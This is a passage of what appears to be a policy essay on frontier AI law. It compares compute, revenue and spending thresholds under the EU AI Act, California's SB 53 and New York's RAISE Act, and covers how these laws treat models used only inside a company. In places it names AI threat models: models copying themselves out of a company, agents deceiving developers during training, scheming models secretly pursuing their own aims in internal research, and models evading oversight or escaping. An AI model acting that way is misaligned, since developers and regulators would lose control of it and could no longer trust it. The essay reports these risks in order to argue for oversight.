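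The Code covers insiders more fully than their argument suggests. Its definition of insider threats includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company, so a rule about handling models can deal with part of the insider problem. But the security commitment is about leaks, theft and unauthorised access, so it might not cover an employee who sabotaged the company's monitoring software without touching a model. The company would at least have to review its safety framework if it had reason to believe its safeguards had become much less effective.

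The Code also makes it harder to abolish a safety procedure in secret. A signatory has to record how and why it changes its safety framework, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it. The company could still stop following the framework without changing the text. It must check at least once a year whether it has followed the framework and note any lapses, but it does this check itself. If a safeguard was never in the framework, the company could drop it without reporting a framework change.

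Ball and Ramakrishnan are therefore right that the law needs to place some duties on the company to cover secrets, staff and internal governance. A law with a model trigger can still include those duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114* page gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how providers might manage systemic risk. Since Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such hybrids, they disagree with the EU less on substance than their language about models suggests.

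They are also less definite about what the law should require than about what should trigger it. They don't endorse a particular set of duties, and they admit that it "is not obvious how, if at all," the law should regulate governance procedures, algorithmic secrets and insider threats. Their options start with disclosure. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble the supervision of nuclear power stations, with continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

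### Where company-level law stops working

Goemans and colleagues describe company-level governance as a foundation for other measures. It makes somebody accountable, builds the company's ability to manage risk, and can better align its incentives with safety. It also lets the company consider together, rather than one at a time, the gains that come from outside the model. They see three limits: company-level rules deal poorly with open-weight models and dispersed development, licensing may protect established companies from competition, and organisational duties can turn into paperwork.

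The second limit depends on how a legislature writes the law. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system for the whole AI industry, based on the supervision that guards against financial crises. It would sort developers into tiers to avoid overburdening small and open-source ones. That would help them compete, but it doesn't solve the problem of dangerous models from small or open-source developers.

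Open weights are the most difficult case. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that once weights are public, "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". The law can still regulate how the company that trained the model tests it and decides whether to publish it, but the company can't control the copies afterwards.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued for regulating the company a few months before his paper with Ramakrishnan. In a footnote he conceded that developers of open models often can't monitor how their models are used or guarantee that safeguards stay in place, and he called the resolution "unclear". He thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks at the time, but that this could change with the next generation.

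Open weights can also weaken the duties of companies that keep their models private. The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. This exemption makes sense for protecting weights, because a thief could download a better model. But as open models improve, the exemption will cover more private models, including those of developers whose unpublished research is still worth stealing.

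Dispersed development is a problem even without open weights. Ball expected any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as algorithms improved and computing costs fell. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to develop would cost $1 million two years later. Thousands of organisations could afford that, and no supervisor could inspect them all as closely as it could inspect a handful of large laboratories.

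Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-level regulation "may not be an adequate approach" if highly dangerous capabilities spread widely, and they treat this as perhaps the more worrying objection to their proposal. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the leading developers would create risks that nobody else did, for example from advanced agents that deceive their developers during training. That seems right, but it defends only part of the original claim. Haigh's forecast about models with public weights also suggests that dangerous hacking capabilities may soon be widespread.

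Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to dangerous models behind the frontier. A separate company-level law might work while only a manageable number of firms could build such models, but they doubt the number would stay manageable. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They most firmly support massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. That defence would probably depend on frontier models, so the companies that build them would still need regulating.

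## Is training compute or company size the better threshold?

A law's duties help only if they apply to the right developers. Lawmakers have used or proposed several numerical thresholds for deciding which developers are covered, but none measures danger directly.

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained one or started to. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

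New York and Illinois now use the same two numbers. New York's law, the RAISE Act, originally counted developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It also covered some distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of a larger one, if they cost more than $5 million in compute. The legislature dropped both provisions in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

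The $500 million revenue threshold looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue test to spare small start-ups. A later committee analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | When a developer can know |
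|---|---|---|
| AI Act | More than 10^25 operations to train one model | Usually before training |
| SB 53, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations; for the heavier duties, also more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Compute usually before training, revenue at the end of the year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | More than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development | When it sets its budget |
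| CSDDD, as amended | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; for foreign companies, more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover | From its accounts |
| Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act, whose threshold selects very large online platforms and search engines, as an example of a threshold based on impact. They also explain that the timing in the last column matters because a law can't easily make a developer take precautions during training if the developer only finds out after release that the law applies.

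### Six times parameters times tokens

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders often estimate it with an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The formula multiplies by six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

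Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N is the number of active parameters. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations per token. The model therefore crosses the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens.

The same model would need 340 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's stock of training text is around 300 trillion tokens, and reports that leading models were using about 15 trillion. A developer could train on the same data repeatedly or generate more, but a capable model of this size could easily fall outside the state laws.

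### What the formula leaves out

The formula works best for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the standard view when governments first adopted compute thresholds was that pretraining took about 99% of a model's training compute. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of training compute, and many expected that share to grow.

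Much of the growth comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. The model may write a huge number of attempts, and a count of its pretraining tokens leaves them all out. SB 53 explicitly counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so a developer that applied the formula only to its pretraining data would underestimate its total under the law.

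When a developer uses one model to write training text (synthetic data) for another, the formula for training compute counts the computation the second model needs to learn from the text, but not the computation used to produce it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total. California's SB 53 doesn't mention it, so the same training run could have different totals under the two laws.

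Training runs also crash, and developers restart them from an earlier checkpoint, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the lost computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention experimental techniques that use a lot of compute and achieve nothing. Counting all of this compute would raise a developer's total without a matching increase in the model's capabilities.

A training compute threshold does not count the computation used to run the finished model, so it misses any capability the model gains from reasoning for longer. Training and use would be harder to separate if models started learning continuously from use. Lawmakers would then have to decide where training stops, and a threshold that counted all use would eventually cover almost any popular model.

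A compute threshold could miss a dangerous model even if training compute were counted perfectly. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The new model might be more dangerous than the old one, but the law wouldn't cover it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer all these questions. They worry that each state will answer them differently, so that a model counts as a frontier model in one state but not in another. They also worry that developers will choose whichever method keeps them below the threshold.

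### How the proxy has aged

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It warns that definitions based on such proxies easily stop serving their purpose. But it also explains that lawmakers like compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and others can check it more easily than most alternatives.

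Training compute began to look like a weaker proxy for capability in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Microsoft researchers estimated that o1-mini has about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan caution that the figure may be mistaken. A model of that size would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, so o1-mini was almost certainly far below it.

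The next year Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model from the same company. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI gaining more from extra training after pretraining than it would have from a larger pretraining run. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered only the weaker one.

No model had reached 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used that figure in a 2023 executive order. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Caputo worried in early 2025 that compute thresholds would stop working if larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models. Epoch's projection suggests almost the opposite problem, that the threshold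 will cover far more models than its designers intended.

Maldonado calls this over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The criticism is fair if the law is meant to cover only frontier models. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be dangerous in 2030, even if 200 other models are more capable by then, unless defences have improved.

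A legislature also needs a way to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new bill to replace the 10^26 threshold. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power.

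### Five developers

The table below applies the triggers to four real developers and one invented firm, which has 40 employees and adapts an open-weight model so that the model can help with dangerous biology. Most entries are judgments, because developers seldom disclose their training compute and private companies disclose little about their spending. "Unclear" marks cases that are too close or too poorly documented to call.

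| Developer | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue | $1 billion AI research | CSDDD size | 45 million EU users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, for ChatGPT's search function |
| Google | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Search and YouTube |
| Mistral | Probably | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | No | Probably not |
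| DeepSeek | Not for V3; unclear for later models | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Almost certainly not | Unclear |
| 40-person firm | No | No | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI and Google meet nearly every test, so the choice of test makes little difference to them. Being based elsewhere doesn't exempt them from the state laws either. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that these laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. The same rule would apply to a Chinese developer whose training compute crossed 10^26 operations.

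The user threshold is the least relevant to catastrophic risk. Google meets it because of services that existed long before its Gemini models, and a model that a company uses only in-house has no outside users. The AI Act treats reach as only one factor in classifying a model, and its benchmark is 10,000 registered business users.

A headcount test fits this industry badly. Mistral is one of Europe's leading AI developers, but the CSDDD would not apply to it because it has far fewer than 5,000 employees. Bommasani and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as headcount. They advise against general size thresholds for this reason, and because such thresholds can cover big companies in other industries that are only trying AI out.

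DeepSeek is their main example of an influential small developer. It trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the AI Act's threshold. V3 became the basis for R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. The Commission could still designate such a model because of its capabilities, but neither California nor New York gives an official that power.

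A revenue threshold can also miss a well-funded developer. A start-up might raise $5 billion, train one of the world's most capable models and have nothing to sell yet. Under SB 53 it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so the heavier duties wouldn't apply until its revenue passed $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year. For catastrophic risk, research spending seems a better measure of a company than revenue, because it's more closely tied to what the company is trying to build.

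The opposite mistake is less serious. *More on SB 53* points out that the law counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A carmaker that trained one huge model for its own robots would therefore be a large frontier developer even if the model earned nothing. The carmaker might dislike this, but it could afford to comply.

### Why every trigger misses the small firm

Suppose the 40-person firm starts with an open-weight model that has 49 billion active parameters and took 10^25 operations to train, and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of text about pathogens. This takes about 3 × 10^20 operations by the formula. The Commission's one-third test for modified models would require about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm could repeat its fine-tuning ten thousand times and still be below that.

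A lower threshold for biology wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The firm's training compute is also far below that, and a language model trained on some extra biology data probably wouldn't count as "primarily" biological.

SB 53 would exclude the firm even if the original model had taken more than 10^26 operations, because a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* is worded slightly differently. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. An earlier draft of the act used California's phrase,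 "the person has used". A lawyer could argue that in Illinois the compute used to train the original model counts toward the total of a firm that modifies it. The argument seems weak, since "using" more naturally refers to the firm's own computing. Even if it succeeded, the firm would still be too small for the heavier duties.

California's legislators acknowledged this gap in the opening findings of SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

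One response is to regulate the original developer more strictly, for example by requiring it to limit how others can modify its model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect this to be necessary, but they don't expect it to prevent every dangerous modification, which is particularly hard when the model's weights are open. A very large number of firms also modify models, and they may not know enough about the original model to judge the risk they have added. Williams and colleagues would therefore place direct duties only on firms that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These duties might include testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

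### Splitting a company to avoid the law

A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year on research could avoid a $1 billion threshold by splitting into two companies that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection seriously but point out that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with such splits. A court can "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding a company's separate legal identity and holding its owners responsible. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. American labour law has a test for treating connected businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these methods to work even better for frontier AI, because there are so few companies that any attempt at evasion would be obvious.

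SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates towards the $500 million threshold. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A large company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI research in a subsidiary with no sales.

California's law deals less clearly with companies that split the computing between them. Suppose one subsidiary pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company then does reinforcement learning with 5 × 10^25 more. The finished model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used 10^26 itself. A court might well disregard the split. This would be easier in New York, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

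New York also makes large frontier developers file an ownership statement. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which should help officials understand how a group of companies is structured. But a company that has split itself up to stay below the size threshold will claim that it doesn't have to file.

A start-up could escape an affiliate test without deceiving anyone. A large technology company could give it money and chips in exchange for a minority stake and the right to use its models. The large company's revenue wouldn't count toward the start-up's total unless it controlled the start-up. A legislature could lower the level of ownership that makes two companies affiliates, but then small companies might come under the law because of ordinary investments.

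A developer can avoid a compute threshold without creating a new company, by stopping training just under the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or by distilling a large model into a small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that regulators would respond by auditing training practices, which would be expensive and bring no matching gain in safety. But any threshold seems to require some checking. Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier AI law in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many decided that it didn't. Compute has an advantage here because data centre operators may be able to confirm how much a developer has used.

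### Combining the triggers

A law that joins two thresholds with "or" covers more models than one that joins them with "and". Versions of California's SB 1047 did each, as Bullock and colleagues explain. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with enough compute that they could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. This would have kept more efficient models under the law. The final version joined its compute and cost thresholds with *and*, so models would have dropped out of the law as computing became cheaper.

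SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that cross both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Of the five developers, probably only OpenAI and Google cross both. Developers that cross only the compute threshold have lighter duties. The revenue threshold makes sense for paperwork that a small company would struggle to afford, but it makes less sense for basic precautions against a catastrophe, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

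A law that covers companies above either a compute threshold or a size threshold works only if each threshold would be reasonable by itself. Revenue is unsuitable as the size threshold because a frontier AI law for every company with $500 million in revenue would cover supermarket chains. The law could instead use spending on AI research, and apply to any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations or spends $1 billion a year on frontier research. It would then cover a start-up that trains a large model but has no revenue, as well as a big laboratory that builds a dangerous system out of many small models.

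Bommasani and colleagues recommend against using compute alone and think it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. They find thresholds based on tests of dangerous capabilities promising, but doubt that enough of the tests are reliable yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such thresholds also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would make the law apply to them.

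A law could reduce that problem by using the two kinds of trigger in order. Developers with high compute or high spending would have to test, and the results would decide which further duties applied. A large developer could no longer avoid the law by not testing, although it might still test badly. The law would still not cover the 40-person firm, because nothing would require it to test.

To cover that firm, a law would need a trigger based on what the firm is doing. It might apply to anyone who deliberately improves a model's ability to design or produce dangerous pathogens, regardless of compute, revenue or staff. Lawmakers would have to define the forbidden abilities carefully, because vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. A firm this small could also do the work on rented computers without any regulator noticing, so the law would mostly help after somebody had reported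 the firm.

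## Does the law reach models before release or models never released?

A developer can exceed all of those thresholds and still have few legal duties for a powerful model, because many duties begin only when the developer offers the model to somebody else. How much this matters depends on what developers do with their models before then and whether they release them at all.

### What companies do with unreleased models

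*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes development, when a company is still building a tool, from internal deployment, when the system already does useful work for the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) points out that this work could be in any department, including human resources and legal. People worry most about the use of these systems for research on AI itself.

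Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that runs on Gemini models, has improved Google's data centres and chip designs, as well as the training of Gemini itself. Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

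OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The gap seems to have narrowed since. According to Pistillo, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that the most capable internal models were on average about two months ahead of the most capable public ones. That average could include one company that releases its models almost immediately and another that keeps one back for half a year.

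Companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards. Researchers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. They may also let a system read the company's code, start training runs or give instructions to other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the system's basic instructions. Ordinary misuse is less likely because the users are known employees. The bigger dangers are theft, sabotage by an insider and loss of control.

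Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) focus on two scenarios in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. In one, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model, which secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, to help build the next models. In the other, a company automates the work of its researchers, its scarcest and most valuable workers, and gains enough power, unnoticed, to threaten democratic institutions. They also expect that companies may increasingly keep their best systems to themselves to stay ahead of competitors. METR's estimate suggests that this hadn't happened on a large scale by spring 2026.

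### Which words of the AI Act matter

The EU dispute starts from Article 2(1)(a), which mentions "putting into service" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Article 3(11) defines the term to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo therefore thinks a developer puts a system into service when it gives the system to its own staff in Europe.

Two other provisions could apply to internal systems. Article 2(1)(b) covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could include an American developer's European office. Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU if somebody uses their system's output inside the EU. A developer in California might come under the Act by sending its system's research results to colleagues in Paris.

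All of this concerns systems, but the duties in Article 55 apply to models. Pistillo suggests two ways an internal model might count as placed on the market.

The first is to read "placing on the market" very broadly, since the supply need only be "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's handbook on product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On this reading, a company that lets its own engineers use a model has placed it on the market. Pistillo doubts, seemingly with good reason, that this fits the natural meaning of the words. It would also almost erase the difference between two terms that the legislators kept apart.

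The second way relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Engineers have to connect a model to code, tools and computing power before it can do research for the company, and those connections make it part of a system. Nearly every useful internal model would therefore come under the Act once staff in Europe started using the system.

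This argument is better, but it depends heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret binding articles but don't let recitals override them. Pistillo relies on that rule to reject a loose reading of Recital 109. A developer could use the same rule against him by arguing that Article 2(1)(a) requires a model to be on the market and that a recital can't add another way of placing it there. Pistillo could reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

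Pistillo also argues that leaving out internal general-purpose models would be strange, because the Act would still apply to an internal system built on a narrower model, such as one that predicts protein shapes, but not to a system built on a more capable and more dangerous general-purpose model. This would happen only if excluding a model also excluded the system built on it, and Article 2(1) doesn't clearly exclude the system.

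The Act also has a geographical limit. If the developer in the earlier example let only its Californian staff use the model, this would be hard to call "own use in the Union". The provision on output might still apply, but it concerns systems rather than models. Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union". A developer could perhaps avoid the Act until release by keeping the model, and anything it produced, from its European offices.

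### The research exemptions

Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as exempting work *on* a model but not work done *with* it. On this reading, the exemption covers engineers while they train and test model A. If they then build A into a system that colleagues use to write training code for model B, that system is in service, and only the work on B is still exempt.

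The line between developing a model and using it is hard to apply because developers often start using a model before they finish it. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and they used the model more and more. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can use a system for real work while collecting data to improve it.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is much too narrow to cover every internal model that does AI research. A general-purpose model that does research, writes product code and drafts contracts has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also exempts "product-oriented" research only until the developer puts the resulting system into service or on the market.

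He gives an example of each. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour safely, and such a "model organism" would probably qualify as scientific. Finding a way to use chips more efficiently in training would be product-oriented, because it directly helps the company make better models.

Many cases will be less obvious, and for those Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it treats research aimed at developing a product as a separate category. By analogy, small and contained AI experiments would count as scientific research, while work that improves a company's products or training methods would not.

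He admits that the analogy has problems. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific but far beyond laboratory scale. A company's purpose may also be unclear, because a general discovery about how models learn can end up in its next product. A developer would probably prefer to cite a recital in EU data protection law that describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court borrowed that definition, the exemption would be considerably wider, although the word "sole" would still limit it.

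The word "or" in Article 2(6), which covers "AI systems or AI models", could also create a loophole. A developer might build a special research system around an ordinary general-purpose model, and the system could then qualify for the exemption even though the model has many other uses. Pistillo leaves open whether this would work.

Article 3(63) may be a bigger obstacle to Pistillo's view than either exemption. It excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model that a developer uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing it on the market. Unlike Article 2(6), it doesn't require the research to be scientific, though Recital 97 adds that research, development and prototyping must be the sole purpose. A model that helps to develop products in-house could therefore fall outside the definition, and then Article 55 wouldn't apply to it. He again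 relies on Recital 97 to argue that once the model is part of a system in service, it counts as placed on the market and the exclusion ends.

The exclusion is even harder to apply to a model that the developer never intends to release. All of its use could count as "before" release, which would exclude the model permanently. Or the exclusion could apply only when a release follows, in which case it wouldn't cover the model at all.

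### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 exempts a company from the model obligations if it uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others, and the use doesn't affect people's rights. In the Q&A that predates the Code of Practice, the European Commission adds a third condition, that the model must not be one with systemic risk, because the recital says such models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

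If the Commission is right, no model in the systemic-risk class can use the exception. A developer could argue that the "relevant" obligations are the ones that apply to models on the market, so the sentence can't extend them to a model that never reaches the market.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. Their examples, as Freshfields lists them, include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The rights condition could apply to an internal model that screens job applicants, but it's less likely to apply to one that designs training runs.

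It isn't clear whether AI research is an essential process. A developer could say that it built good models before AI could help, so it doesn't need the help now. The Commission could reply that a company whose code is 90% AI-written depends on the model that writes it. The Commission's argument gets stronger as companies automate more of their work. The argument would be much weaker for a model that a company used only to trade on financial markets, because the company might not be providing a service. Such a model would then come under the Act only if the Commission's third condition were correct and the developer had built the model into a system and put that system into service in the EU.

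The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them may have to go to court.

A later FAQ from the AI Office covered modified models, open source, energy use and incident reports, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE doesn't list internal deployment among the FAQ's subjects. The FAQ dates from before enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission official has since argued that the Act applies when a model under test escapes, but the remarks quoted in the press are not formal guidance, and the argument wouldn't cover a model that stays where its developer put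 it.

### A planned release and no release at all

Pistillo warns against confusing two questions. The first is whether a developer has duties before it releases a model that the Act will certainly cover. The second is whether internal use alone brings a model under the Act.

The Commission says the law reaches models before release, despite the exemption for research and testing. According to its Q&A, duties such as notification and risk assessment already concern the development phase of models "intended for" the market. The AI Office expects to start talking to developers early in this phase. Signatories of the Code go further by promising to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

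For the developer that plans to release its model on 1 June, this covers much of the danger between March and May. For example, a thief could steal the weights in April, and a developer that had ignored security until release could hardly claim to have mitigated the risk.

If the developer never plans to release the model, the Commission's reasoning doesn't apply, because the model isn't intended for the market. Only the argument about internal use is left. A developer might also not know months ahead whether it will release a model, distil it into a smaller one, or decide that it's too dangerous or too valuable to share. A law that depends on the developer's intentions is difficult to enforce when those intentions can change every week.

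Duties that apply only once a model is released give developers a slightly odd incentive. If a company's tests suggest that a model is extremely dangerous, keeping it in-house protects the public from misuse, as a regulator would want. But it may also free the company from duties to secure the model and limit what it can do inside the company, just when those duties matter most.

### California and New York regulate internal use explicitly

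California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report about a model only when it deploys that model. But Kwon and Casper, who compared the laws as of January 2026, found that both also give large frontier developers duties about internal use.

A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must review these assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments, normally every three months, and note in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use.

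| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential summaries to the state | Every three months | Every three months |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Register with the state | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
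| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No equivalent provision |

California's law also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and to update them monthly on the investigation. New York requires a large developer to register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Its law covers only models with some connection to New York, so it might not cover a model that a company trained and used in California.

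Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. These measures can conflict. A thousand employees might use one model to summarise meetings, while a single engineer lets another manage the computers that train its successor. Many people would call only the first use extensive, though the second is surely more dangerous. The summaries and incident reports don't depend on this word, so the uncertainty mainly affects the duty to review assessments before internal use grows.

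Timing could be a bigger problem for the summaries. If a developer used each new model in-house for two months before releasing it, and reported every three months, about a third of its models would become public before the next summary was due. The summaries would work better for a model that stayed in-house for years.

The duties on internal use also apply only to companies above the revenue threshold, so they don't cover a laboratory that keeps all its models in-house and sells nothing, even though outsiders know least about this kind of company.

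### Three gaps in four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper compare the two state laws with the AI Act (including the Code) and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. They find three gaps in all four: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and regulators who lack information. For the AI Act, they rely on an earlier memo by Pistillo, introduced in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). They also thank him for his comments, so their agreement with him on EU law doesn't independently support his view.

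The disputes about Recital 97 and "extensively" illustrate the first gap. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) was more optimistic. It examined more than 20 passed and proposed US and EU legal texts and concluded that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. That reading works only where legislators leave the word's meaning open, and the state laws and the federal bill define it narrowly. The state laws still cover internal use, but only because their drafters addressed it separately.

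The second gap exists because an internal system can change every day. A public product needs some stability, since customers build on it, but employees can fine-tune an internal model on the company's code, connect it to new tools or make several different versions of it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. Ten changes that each improved its performance by 5%, for example, would compound to an improvement of about 63%.

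The Code calls for a new assessment when a model changes materially, which is more sensible than waiting for a fixed date. California and New York combine regular summaries with criteria that developers write themselves. Under all three, the company largely decides which changes matter. A company that wanted to avoid an assessment could describe each change as minor, and it would often be right about each change taken individually.

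Kwon and Casper's third gap is the hardest to close. Customers complain about a released product, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but an internal system gets none of this attention. A regulator may have the power to demand a model's code and weights, but it can't use that power well if it doesn't know the model exists. Even under the state laws, officials receive summaries without the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way to check the summaries.

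They say the AI Office has a similar problem. The Code requires a detailed Model Report only when a company places a model on the market, so for a model that stays inside the company, the Office would mainly see the general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. This doesn't fit well with their own reading of Recital 97, because if internal use in a system counts as placing the model on the market, the developer should owe a Model Report for that use too. A court that accepted Pistillo's argument about scope would therefore also give the AI Office more information about internal models.

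### Would a company-level trigger close the gaps?

A law that applied to every developer above a certain level of spending on AI research would remove much of the first gap, because nobody would need to argue about what "placing on the market" means.

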